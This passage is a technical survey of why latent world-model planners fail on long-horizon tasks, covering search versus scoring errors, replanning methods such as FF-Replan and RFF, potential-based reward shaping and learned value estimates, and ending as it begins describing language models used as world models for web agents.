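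For distant two-room goals, the score is the main cause of failure, since the planner from You et al., using exact predictions, reached all of them once it had a better score. For near goals, the retrieved starting plans from Gao et al. and the path-length score from You et al. each raised success above 98 percent. Those failures probably occur only when the score has a local optimum away from the goal and the search starts where it gets stuck there.

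### The main cause on each kind of task

When the goal is within the planning horizon, most of the released planners' navigation failures come from how they search. The exception is PointMaze with a small search, where prediction errors make the planner's final choice worse. Once the goal is beyond the horizon and a wall blocks the direct route, the score matters most.

Prediction errors are the main problem when a robot arm handles objects and the goal is near, at least on Metaworld. Pushing a T-shaped block is mostly a search problem at short range. At long range, the cause of failure is unclear, because You and colleagues' planner still failed 64 percent of the time with exact predictions and a better score. Moving a cube to a near goal also seems to depend more on search than on the score. Starting the search from a recording raised the success rate by 22 percentage points in one study,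 and a better score raised it by 10 in another, but the two planners had very different initial success rates.

Successful plans are more common in all of these tasks than in the hardest problems. In the first round of Zhang and Li's search with JEPA-WM, about one candidate in 10 succeeded in PointMaze, one in 900 with the block and one in 4,600 in Wall. The block figure rests on only ten successes and the Wall figure on two. In the invented task with one right sequence, by contrast, one 10-step plan in 9.8 million works.

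Nobody has yet run a search with exact dynamics and checked the candidates from every round, under both latent distance and a better score. Jia and colleagues came closest, though they used learned predictions and near goals. They executed DINO-WM's candidates from rounds 1, 15 and 30 for the T-shaped block, and found a working plan in only 3 of 20 failures. So in those rounds the search rarely discarded a working plan because of its score, although it may have discarded plans that could have led to one.

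Repeating the check on distant goals, with and without a much larger first batch, would show whether working plans appear early and then vanish. If they do, the score is at fault. If they appear under the better score but never under latent distance, latent distance failed to guide the search towards them. If they appear only when the first batch is larger, they were too rare for the original search to find.

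## Whether replanning repairs the failure

A bad plan does less harm if the planner observes the result of each action and plans again. Designers of latent planners often count on this, so they keep rollouts short and expect new observations to correct the plan. But replanning evidently cannot repair every long-range failure. Lang and Toussaint's planners made a new plan before every action in the competition problems, and UCT still failed in all 100 trials of a Blocksworld problem with exact rules.

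### What a new observation can correct

Replanning helps most when a correct plan fails by chance. In the invented task with one right sequence of 20 actions, each right action works with probability 0.95, so a robot that carries out the right plan without checking the results succeeds 36 percent of the time. If a failed action changes nothing and the robot can see that it failed, the robot can repeat it, and with time for 25 actions its success rate rises to 99.9 percent. If half of all failures lead to a dead end, the rate cannot exceed 59 percent, however much time the robot has. If every failure leads to a dead end, the rate stays at 36 percent.

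Observations also limit drift. In the earlier example of a model that amplifies its existing errors, the error could reach 187 mm after 20 steps but only 7.4 mm after five. A robot that makes an observation every five steps therefore stays within 7.4 mm of its planner's prediction. However, the planner still chooses the first action by comparing 20-step predictions, which are as unreliable as before.

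Other problems recur with every new plan. Suppose the model predicts that the robot can push a block through a wall. The robot pushes, the block stays where it is, and the planner proposes the same push again because the observation has updated the state but not the model. Similarly, a 25-step planning horizon is still too short for a goal 100 steps away when the planner replans, unless the robot has moved closer by the right route.

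Repeating a search that is too small doesn't help much. If only one sequence of 10 actions is right, a search through 9,000 random plans will include it 0.09 percent of the time. If the robot does no harm between searches, fifty of them would find it 4.5 percent of the time, the same as a single search through 450,000 plans.

### What replanning costs

With full replanning, the planner runs a complete search before every action. In the 20-step example, where failed actions change nothing, the robot needs about 21 actions on average, so the planner runs about 21 searches. A planner that replans only on deviation searches once at the start and once after each unexpected result, which averages about two searches in total.

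Replanning on deviation requires recognising the deviation. This is easy when states are lists of facts, such as "a is on b". A neural network's prediction almost never matches the next observation exactly, so the designer has to set a tolerance or have the agent replan on a fixed schedule. Some deviations don't matter. Hiatt and Simmons (2007), in *Towards probabilistic plan management*, replan only when a conflict in the plan is likely to arise during execution. In simulation, this saved much of the time spent replanning, with little loss of quality.

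A planner can also search at every step but start from its previous plan, so that each search needs fewer predictions. The planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* does this with three rounds of 100 candidates, each five steps long. Each decision takes 1,500 predictions, compared with 45,000 for LeWorldModel's largest search, but 100 decisions take 150,000.

### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

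The best-known planner that replans when the agent deviates from its plan is FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. As Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe in *FF-Replan*, it determinizes the problem by removing its randomness, then passes the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without randomness, and follows the plan that FF returns. If the agent lands in a state that FF-Replan has no action for, it calls FF again from there.

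The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every outcome into a separate deterministic action. Suppose driving takes a car to the next town with probability 0.9 and gives it a flat tyre with probability 0.1. FF can then choose between "drive and arrive" and "drive and get a flat tyre", as if the driver could choose the outcome. When the agent executes the plan, FF-Replan translates either choice back into ordinary driving.

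The later version chooses an action only if it begins some sequence that could reach the goal. The 2004 version can miss such sequences because it considers only each action's most likely outcome. In one travel problem, the action that completes a journey usually fails when tried, so the 2004 version plans as if it never works and finds no way to reach the goal.

The table shows how many of 30 trials each version solved on some of the 2004 problems. Yoon and colleagues tested the later version after the competition.

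| Problem | Dead ends? | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxworld, 15 cities | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Travel with rare successes | – | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, driver can call for a spare | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, no help available | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

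The two tyre problems give the clearest comparison. In both, one route has spare tyres and the other has none. When the driver could call for a spare, both versions of FF-Replan succeeded every time. When a flat tyre without a spare was a dead end, they succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, although another planner solved the problem every time.

Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the 2006 competition problems, though it was not an official entry. It solved 77 percent of the trials across nine domains, against 54 percent for the official winner, and beat the winner in eight of the nine. But it often wasted actions. Its successful Blocksworld trials averaged 73 actions, about twice the average for a planner that solved every trial.

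Yoon and colleagues attributed most of FF-Replan's performance to FF's search heuristics, and did not take these results as proof that a planner can ignore probabilities. They found that exploding blocks were much less of a threat in the 2006 problems than in the 2004 ones. In many of the 2006 tyre problems the choice of route hardly mattered, and in the others FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky. FF's search heuristics may also explain why Blocksworld was the one domain in which FF-Replan had done better than Lang and Toussaint's planners. Blocksworld requires long plans, which call for a good search, and an agent that drops a block can pick it up again.

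### A short route into a dead end

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007), Little and Thiebaux examined when a planner that discards probabilities must do worse than one that uses them, and called such problems "probabilistically interesting". According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, although both could still lead to the goal. The ordinary Blocksworld of 2004 does not qualify because it has no dead ends.

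The simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can climb down without it, which takes one action but ends in a fatal fall 40 percent of the time. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions, but someone is certain to put the ladder back.

The 2004 version of FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome of climbing down, a safe descent, so it finds a one-action plan. The all-outcomes version has a separate action for that outcome, "climb down safely," and finds the same plan. Either way, the person dies 40 percent of the time, and replanning cannot help after the fatal fall. With five such roofs in a row, only 8 percent of attempts would succeed, although a safe plan exists for every roof.

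Climbing is a bad choice only because a fall is a dead end. If a fall did no harm and put the person back on the roof, climbing would take 1.7 attempts on average, fewer than the two actions of the safe route.

Little and Thiebaux also considered a conversion that keeps some information about probabilities. It gives an outcome with probability p a cost of −log p, so the lowest-cost plan is the one whose sequence of outcomes is most likely. With natural logarithms, climbing safely costs 0.51 and the ladder route costs nothing, so the planner calls for help. But this conversion can fail on other problems. Suppose that calling for help could bring any one of ten neighbours, each with probability 0.1, and that any of them would put the ladder back. Each of these outcomes would cost 2.30, so the planner would climb again, because it doesn't add up the probabilities of the different ways a call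 can succeed.

### Planning for surprises in advance

FF-Hindsight, which Yoon et al. (2008) introduced in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, reintroduces the probabilities by sampling possible futures, each of which fixes in advance what every action would do at every step. FF makes a plan for each future, and FF-Hindsight picks the action with the best average result. On the roof, climbing is fatal in about 40 percent of the futures and calling for help in none, so FF-Hindsight calls for help. It did better than FF-Replan on many problems.

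FF-Hindsight's averages can still be too optimistic, because FF is given the outcome of every action in each future before it plans. For example, a corridor might end in ten levers, each of which opens the exit half the time and otherwise locks it for good. An agent that enters the corridor then has a 50 percent chance of getting out. But at least one lever works in 1,023 of 1,024 futures, and FF picks a working one in each of those. FF-Hindsight would therefore choose the corridor over a route that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

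The method also takes a lot of computation. For each decision, it runs FF from every possible result of every available action in every sampled future. With 10 actions, two results for each and 30 futures, that makes 600 calls to FF, whereas FF-Replan would make at most one.

In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010) reduced this computation in two ways. Their planner reuses its earlier plans as long as events match them, and it evaluates only actions that begin a plan in at least one sampled future. The improved planner was competitive with the winner of each competition on that year's problems. However, it can overlook the only safe action. If ten risky actions can each reach the goal immediately and a safe route takes two steps, the safe route is the shortest only in futures where all ten risky actions fail, so the planner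 may never evaluate it.

RFF (Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, 2008), which won the 2008 competition, prepares for deviations before the agent acts. It starts with one path from FF, looks for states off that path that an unlikely outcome could lead to, and calls FF again from each. It repeats this until simulated runs seldom end in a state without a planned action. New paths can lead back to states the plan already covers, which avoids repeating work.

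In the full title of the RFF paper, "low probability of failure" means a low probability of having to replan, not of missing the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues say that RFF does not handle dead ends. In the roof example, RFF's first path would be the climb, and replanning after a fatal fall would find no plan.

Planning for only a few unlikely outcomes may be enough. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) let the planner consider up to k unlikely outcomes along any path and ignore further ones. With k = 0 and one likely outcome per action, this is the 2004 version of FF-Replan. With k = 1, the planner takes the fall into account and calls for help. In their experiments, which counted the cost of replanning as part of the cost of reaching the goal, considering some unlikely outcomes improved performance over standard determinization.

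FF-Replan and its successors had correct models in these competitions, so their failures came from how they planned. A flawed model can make performance worse, as it did when FF-Replan used learned rules to turn a tower upside down. Replanning then starts from a correct observation but uses the same false rules.

### Replanning with a learned model of a robot arm

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (September 2026) measures how much observation helps a latent planner. A simulated arm attempts sixteen Metaworld tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing an object, with 20 episodes of each. An expert program needs 16 to 53 control steps per task, typically about 33. Each control step is two actions.

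Five existing image encoders were left unchanged, and a small network for each learned to predict how the encoder's latents respond to actions. Each network learned to make five predictions in a row from its own outputs. Most of the planning tests use the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder.

The planner receives an image of the completed task. Before each control step, it runs a small CEM search starting from its previous plan, and scores each candidate by its smallest distance to the goal latent over all predicted steps. The arm then executes the first control step of the plan. In one condition, the planner receives an observation of the result. In the other, which the researchers call pure imagination, it receives only the initial observation and uses its own predictions as the state from then on. An episode lasts at most 100 control steps.

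| Condition | Five-step rollouts | Thirty-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination | 23% | 36% |
| Observing after every control step | 30% | 52% |

The planner runs a new search at every control step in both conditions, so the difference between the rows measures only the benefit of observing the current state. Observing it helped only a little when the rollouts were too short to reach the goal. In an earlier test with three encoders and four tasks, it raised success from 31 to 35 percent, which could be due to chance. It helped about twice as much with thirty-step rollouts, as would be expected if correcting the current state is useful mainly when rollouts from that state can reach the goal.

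Most of the advantage of longer rollouts does not come from their extra computation. With 17 candidates per round instead of 100, the thirty-step planner used about as much computation as the five-step one and still succeeded in 47 percent of episodes. However, longer rollouts could reduce success when the planner relied only on the model's predictions, without new observations. In a door-closing task, success under this condition fell from 85 to 35 percent.

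To learn why short rollouts fail, the researchers stopped expert demonstrations at various points and compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random alternatives. They counted a model as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 percent of the alternatives scored better than the expert's steps. With five-step rollouts, the five encoders were reliable only for targets up to five or ten steps ahead. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. On recordings of a real robot, the range was zero to five recorded steps.

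The problem disappeared when the rollout was as long as the distance to the target. When both were 20 steps, the expert's actions scored better than all 100 alternatives every time on the four tasks tested. With five-step rollouts towards the same targets, the expert's actions for closing a drawer scored worse than about 75 percent of random ones. A planner that ranks actions this way will choose badly however often it replans.

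The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, so its predictions were exact, and replaced latent distance with the true distance between the current and target positions of the hand, gripper and object. The planner still looked five steps ahead and replanned after every control step. Its target was a state from an expert's run, a fixed number of steps ahead of the arm's current progress. With targets five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92 percent of episodes. With targets 20 steps ahead, it succeeded in 41 percent, compared with 40 percent using the learned model.

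The planner had perfect predictions and saw the true state at every control step, so this result is strong evidence against relying on feedback alone. Longer rollouts helped here too. On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps away, extending rollouts from five steps to 20 raised success from 4 to 46 percent with the same amount of computation. With the learned model, the same change raised success from 17 to 29 percent. Searching more candidates did not make up for short rollouts. On three tasks where the learned model's planner had failed in all 60 episodes, it failed in all 60 again with ten times as many candidates.

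A better score might have made short rollouts sufficient, as it did for the distant two-room goals, but scores learned from the expert demonstrations did no better than latent distance. The exact-dynamics test doesn't show whether a better score would be enough, because its score was also a plain distance rather than an estimate of the steps remaining.

**Proposals from a trained policy.** The final tests used actions proposed by π0, a robot policy that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs actions directly. The researchers had trained it further on Metaworld. At each control step, π0 proposed eight action sequences, and the world model selected the one whose predicted states came closest to a point five steps ahead in an expert's run. This raised the success rate from 65 percent for the policy alone to 77 percent, and the rate did not fall on any task.

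When used alone, the policy also received a new observation at every control step, so feedback does not explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from the expert's states, which the policy never saw. But choosing with an untrained predictor gave worse results than using the policy alone, so those states were not enough by themselves.

CEM reached 76 percent success with the same kind of nearby targets, so the main benefit of the proposals was that the planner evaluated 8 candidates per control step instead of 300. The proposals also limited what the planner could do. On variants of familiar tasks, choosing among the proposals raised success from 25 to 49 percent, while CEM with the same kind of targets reached 99 percent.

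### Many small searches or one large one

A planner with a fixed amount of computation can run one large search or several smaller ones. In the invented task with five options per step, suppose the right sequence has six actions, each of which always works, and any wrong action is fatal. A single search through 9,000 random plans finds the right sequence 44 percent of the time. If the planner instead divides the 9,000 plans equally among six searches, one before each action, and keeps the right plan once it finds it, the first search succeeds only 9 percent of the time. When that search fails, the robot has to guess its first action, and four guesses in five are fatal. With six searches, the robot completes the task about 18 percent of the time.

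If each action works only 95 percent of the time, a robot that plans with the single large search and executes the plan without looking would succeed in 32 percent of attempts. If failed actions change nothing and the robot can repeat them, the rate returns to 44 percent without more search. In this case the robot needs frequent observations, but the planner doesn't need to search again after each one.

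Zhang and Li's tests fit this reasoning. One large search did better than replanning on the T-shaped block task, where few plans worked. Replanning did better in PointMaze, where prediction errors often led the planner to choose a bad plan.

Observing more often than the model requires improves planning little. In one of the robot-arm tests with nearby expert targets, the planner still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on four task variants when it received a new observation only once every ten control steps. It failed when it received one only every 25 steps.

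Frequent replanning is therefore worthwhile when the goal is within the planning horizon, the agent can recover from its mistakes, and predictions go wrong within a few steps. When predictions hold up but working plans are rare, the same computation is better used for a wider search before the first action. If the goal is beyond the horizon, longer rollouts help more than frequent replanning or a wider search, unless the planner has a better way to score plans or nearer targets. Where a mistake can be permanent, the planner has to account for it before the agent acts.

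## Whether intermediate rewards repair the failure

Lang and Toussaint wrote that rewarding progress avoids the failure on long plans. Their evidence from Boxworld cannot settle this, because many different plans succeed there. But there is a good argument for the idea, and later research has tested several versions of it.

### How a signal along the way shrinks the search

In the invented task with five options per step, a planner that learns only whether a whole ten-step sequence works may have to try all 9,765,625 sequences. If it gets a signal after every right action, it can find each action in at most five trials, for a total of at most 50. A single signal halfway splits the problem into two searches of at most 3,125 trials each, or 6,250 in total.

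These figures assume that the planner can solve each stage separately and that nothing undoes its progress. Suppose 25 different first halves trigger the signal, but only one leaves the second half possible. A robot that acts on the first signal it finds will reach a dead end 96 percent of the time. A planner that stays in simulation can try every second half after each of the 25, which takes at most 81,250 trials in all, still less than a hundredth of the original number.

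Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure how far ahead a search must look to find the right next action if it uses random play to evaluate the states it reaches. In the ten-step task, random play after the right first action reaches the goal about once in two million tries, so looking one step ahead doesn't reveal which option is better. If every right action is rewarded, trying each option once is enough to find the right one.

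"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tabulates every state of 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, the action that did best when followed by random play was always optimal. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps of lookahead are needed to find an optimal action when random play is used to evaluate what follows, predicted how much intermediate rewards would help.

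Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, prove a similar benefit for value iteration, which repeatedly updates a stored value for every state. In one small grid with the goal 8 steps from the start, value iteration needs 8 rounds to find a route. With rewards at two checkpoints, it needs 3, the length of the longest stretch between rewards. The saving is modest because value iteration merges routes that lead to the same state. For a planner that compares whole sequences of moves, with four choices at each step, the same rewards would reduce the search from 65,536 sequences to 144.

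The proof requires checkpoints that the agent can pass only once. If different routes have different checkpoints, the agent may miss the shortest route because it heads for the nearest reward.

Zhai and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the rewards, as none of the 2010 experiments did. Their agent, which had no world model, learned to play a small Pacman game. It received 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss. The table shows how often the agent won after different amounts of training.

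| Reward per food pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewards for food made learning much faster but hardly changed the final result. The reward for survival ruined the final result because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating.

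### Rewards that cancel around a loop

An agent can collect a survival reward at every step, and other well-meant rewards also have the flaw that the agent can collect them repeatedly. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on the paper of the same name, describes a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding towards its goal but received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents such loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route the agent prefers.

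Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing the best policy. They give each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The bicycle would now lose on the way back what it gained on the way out.

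Over H steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^H·Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the agent acts forever and γ is below 1, the term γ^H·Φ(s_H) shrinks to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. The same paper proves that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change preserves the best policy in every task.

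For a planner with a short horizon, the last term, γ^H·Φ(s_H), does not vanish. All its plans start in the same state, so Φ(s₀) cannot affect its choice. Shaping therefore amounts to adding this term as a value estimate at the end of each plan. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats the term as a bias and credits the observation to Marek Grześ (2017). Grześ removed the bias by adjusting the potential at the end of an episode, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). If the term were removed at the end of every short plan, the extra rewards would add up to the same total for all plans and could not guide the choice.

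If the potential is the true optimal value V*, the planner only needs to look one step ahead, as with a perfect step estimate. It scores each action by r + γV*(s′), the highest return the agent can get by taking that action.

A bad potential can keep a planner with a short horizon from reaching the goal, even though adding a potential doesn't change which policy is optimal. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, γ is 0.9, the goal is worth 10, and an agent receives 100 for every step it spends in a certain state. Staying there forever is worth 1,000, so the agent never goes to the goal. Now suppose the goal is one step away and the 100 is a potential instead of a reward. Staying forever then totals −100 and going to the goal totals −90, so the goal is the better choice. But a planner that looks H steps ahead counts only part of the loss from staying, because the potential still adds 100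 × 0.9^H at the end of its plan. This is more than the goal's 10 until H reaches 22, so a planner with a shorter horizon stays every time it replans.

The usual score of a latent planner is a potential of this kind. If Φ is minus the squared distance to the goal and there are no other rewards, shaping ranks plans exactly as the final distance does. Shaping can remove loops and still leave local optima, as when a dot presses against a wall because the goal lies behind it.

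### Short horizons with a value estimate at the end

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a guess h of the optimal value to shorten the horizon deliberately. Their method, HuRL, replaces the reward and the discount with

r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′) and λγ.

When λ is 1, the agent solves the original problem. When λ is 0, it looks one step ahead and relies on h, a guess at the optimal value, for everything after that. If h is within ε of the optimal value everywhere, relying on it loses at most ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))²·ε. Looking further ahead greatly reduces the harm that errors in h can do. With γ = 0.99, the bound falls from 10,000ε at λ = 0 to about 35ε at λ = 0.95.

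Adding the same constant to h everywhere changes nothing, because only differences between states matter. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells, where a small reward lies close by on the left and the better route, to the right, begins with a penalty. For h, they tried the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy that goes left. The random policy earned less from the starting cell, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones. With λ = 0.5, the random policy's values led the agent to the best policy, and the short-sighted policy's values did not.

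In a simulated reaching task with no reward until the arm arrived, HuRL used a guess at each state's value based on distance, and learned much faster than the standard algorithm. Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same guess did worse than no shaping at all, probably because it changed the scale of the rewards and the learner still had to work out consequences over the full horizon. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping helps certain learners no more than better starting estimates would. To benefit fully from a good value estimate, an agent also has to shorten its horizon.

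Learned values can make up for a short horizon even when the model is exact. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) gave several planners the true dynamics of a hopping robot whose target speed kept changing. A planner without a value estimate matched the speed closely but periodically fell over, and its reward averaged −0.30 per step. POLO, which adds learned values at the end of its plans, averaged 0.57. On a simulated humanoid in an unchanging world, the two did equally well.

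DeepMind's MuZero (2019) popularized combining planning in a learned model with a learned estimate of the value of the states where planning stops. It used tree search and learned chess, shogi, Go and Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the next image. TD-MPC (2022) and TD-MPC2 (2024) brought the combination to continuous control. TD-MPC2 samples plans only three steps long and adds a learned estimate of the final state's value.

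Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, take this further with a latent model that learns nothing except to predict values. If a recording reaches some state d steps later, that state can serve as a goal, and the value of the earlier state is

−(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ),

the discounted cost of paying 1 for each step. The model learns to produce latents from which a second network can read this value. To plan, VPFlow rewards each imagined step by r + γV(ẑ′) − V(ẑ), which is potential-based shaping with the learned value as the potential. It also limits its search to action sequences that a policy trained on the recordings might propose.

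Across 17 OGBench datasets with direct access to the state, VPFlow succeeded 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.9 percent for the best non-hierarchical model-free method. Across 13 datasets with images, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 percent. VPFlow also outperformed the latent planners LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2. Its errors in predicting latents were orders of magnitude larger than those of the same model trained to predict states, and training it to reduce these errors lowered its success rate. This is good evidence that planning needs accurate values more than accurate states. But the comparison with the other latent planners cannot show how much the values contribute, because VPFlow also restricts which actions it considers.

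### How far a learned value helps latent planners

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tested learned values without changing the world model. They begin with a proof that accurate prediction does not make latent distance meaningful. If a model predicts perfectly, stretching its latent space in one direction and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the predictions perfect. But the right stretch can make either of two goals look closer than the other, as long as they do not lie along the same line from the current state.

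Their value function, or critic, estimates the number of steps left to the goal, like the step estimates of Singh and of Li and colleagues. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state toward one plus the estimate for the next state. If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, the critic can learn how far C is from A. It can also learn that a trip is longer in one direction than in the other.

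The August 2026 study also introduces RP1, a planner that learns to improve plans. RP1 starts with a plan in which every action is zero and rolls it out in the world model. A small network then receives the plan, the critic's value for the final state, and the direction in which changing each action would improve that value. The network outputs a change to the whole plan. After eight such changes, RP1 has used nine rollouts, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

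All the planners look 25 time steps ahead. The table gives success rates for CEM with latent distance, CEM with the critic, and RP1.

| Task and goal offset | CEM, LeWorldModel | RP1, LeWorldModel | CEM, PLDM | RP1, PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 25 | 84.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% → 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Two rooms, 100 | 13.3% → 73.0% | 99.3% | 52.0% → 49.3% | 94.0% |
| Reaching with an arm, 25 | 98.7% → 88.0% | 100.0% | 96.7% → 75.3% | 99.3% |
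| Moving a cube, 25 | 74.0% → 80.0% | 92.7% | 62.7% → 75.3% | 85.3% |
| Moving a cube, 100 | 58.0% → 77.7% | 85.3% | 58.7% → 69.3% | 83.7% |

For near goals in the two rooms, the critic raised the success rates of CEM and two other standard planners to between 94 and 100 percent. Sommer and Schilling conclude that a good critic matters more there than the search method. That does not hold for far goals, where the same three planners reached only 68 to 73 percent with LeWorldModel and 49 to 53 percent with PLDM. RP1 reached at least 94 percent with either model, so good plans were available. The success rates are not enough to tell whether the standard planners failed to find those plans or chose others that the critic overrated.

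The critic made CEM worse on the arm task, where latent distance already worked well. RP1 succeeded on that task with the critic, perhaps because it makes a few learned corrections instead of picking the best-scored of thousands of plans. The cube results look better than they are because a robot that does nothing succeeds 56.0 percent of the time at offset 25 and 45.3 percent at offset 100. RP1 must also be retrained for each world model and goal distance, and Sommer and Schilling used 43,200 simulated episodes per setting to choose which trained version to test.

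### Errors in predicted rewards and values

A learned reward or value can mislead the search just as a learned model can, but errors in a potential mostly cancel. If a planner adds up 25 separately predicted rewards, each off by at most 0.02, the total can be off by 0.5. If the rewards are differences in a potential that is off by at most 0.02, only the potential's error at the final state can affect the ranking of plans.

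An error of 0.02 in the value estimate can still be too large for a planner that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.98, and the goal is 100 steps away. The true value is then 0.98^100, or 0.133. One correct step raises it by only 0.003, much less than the error. Twenty-five correct steps raise it by 0.087, which is more than the combined error of 0.04 when two estimates are each off by 0.02. Longer plans therefore tolerate worse value estimates, but they are also harder to find.

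A good value function does not help if the model predicts the wrong state. Sommer and Schilling found that in RP1's failures with the cube, the gripper often missed while LeWorldModel predicted that the cube had attached to the arm. The critic then gave a high value to a state that the robot never reached. Training the model further on the planner's attempts and then retraining RP1 raised success from 92.7 to 95.0 percent with LeWorldModel and from 85.3 to 93.3 percent with PLDM.

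### Tasks that require a temporary setback

Rewards for progress can mislead a planner even when all its predictions are right. In the Sussman anomaly, a classic puzzle, block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

Suppose the robot's score is the number of these two relations that hold. Putting B on C right away raises the score to 1 but buries A under both other blocks. The robot would then have to take B off again, move C to the table, put B back on C, and put A on top. The first of these four moves lowers the score, and the score does not exceed 1 until the last. A planner that looks one move ahead puts B on C and gets stuck. If it looked three moves ahead, it would solve the puzzle from the starting position, but once B was on C it would need to look four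 moves ahead.

A better reward counts a block only if it and everything beneath it are in their final places. Putting B on C while C is still on A then earns nothing. Moving C to the table earns the first point, putting B on C earns the second, and putting A on B earns the third, so even a planner that looks only one move ahead succeeds. In larger Blocksworld problems, the robot never has to lose a point, but it may have to clear away several blocks before it can earn the next one. Lang and Toussaint's claim is therefore plausible even for Blocksworld, provided the designer picks the right reward. Rewarding every block that sits on the right neighbour could make planning harder.

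The ideal potential would count the remaining moves: three at the start, two after moving C to the table, and four after the tempting mistake. But computing these numbers amounts to solving the puzzle. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that true potentials are usually unknown in complex environments, so practical methods use approximate signals of progress and give up the guarantee.

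### Learning values before the first success

Learned values remove the need for someone to design intermediate rewards, but the agent must learn them from experience. In the Pacman test without food rewards, the agent won 0.6 percent of its games after 1,000 episodes and 89.5 percent after 1,500. It probably learned little until it had won a few games by chance. In a task where success is rarer, the agent may never succeed by chance often enough to start learning.

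A common remedy is hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever state a recording reached as if it had been the goal. Failed attempts then show how to reach many states. VPFlow learns this way, as does Sommer and Schilling's critic. But a recording shows only how long one route took. If the agent wandered for 60 steps to a place 20 steps away, VPFlow's training target reflects the 60 steps. Sommer and Schilling's critic gives more weight to the shorter estimates in its data, which brings its own estimate closer to the length of the best route.

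Neither method can learn much about states that no recording reaches. Suppose that in the ten-step task any wrong action ends the attempt, and that the agent makes 10,000 random attempts. On average, about three of them get the first five actions right, and fewer than one gets the first six right. Relabelling can teach the agent how to return to the fifth step, but the recordings contain nothing about the last four steps.

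If the agent returned to the fifth step and made another 10,000 random attempts from there, about three would reach the goal. Two rounds of learning could then replace a search through millions of sequences. But before the first success, nothing in the data shows that the fifth step is progress towards the goal, so the agent needs some other reason to return there, such as a preference for rarely visited states or a reward from a designer who already knows part of the route.

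## Planning with language models as world models

A language model can serve as a world model by predicting the result of an action in words. Given a description of a web page and the action "click Checkout", it can describe the page that should come next. Its training text covers a good deal about websites, kitchens and file systems, so a planner may need few or no recordings from the environment. Long simulations still go wrong, and the best evidence of this comes from studies that replay simulated plans in the real environment.

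### From proposal to action

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order on a shop's website. It chooses each action in four stages:

1. The language model proposes a few actions, such as opening the "Orders" page or the "Help" page.
2. It predicts the page that each action leads to. To look further ahead, it proposes an action on the predicted page and predicts the page after that.
3. It scores each simulated path by how promising the result looks. A typical score is the average rating Σ r · P(r), where r runs from 1 to 9 and P(r) is the probability that the model gives to that rating.
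4. The agent executes the first action of the best path and observes the real page, and the cycle begins again.

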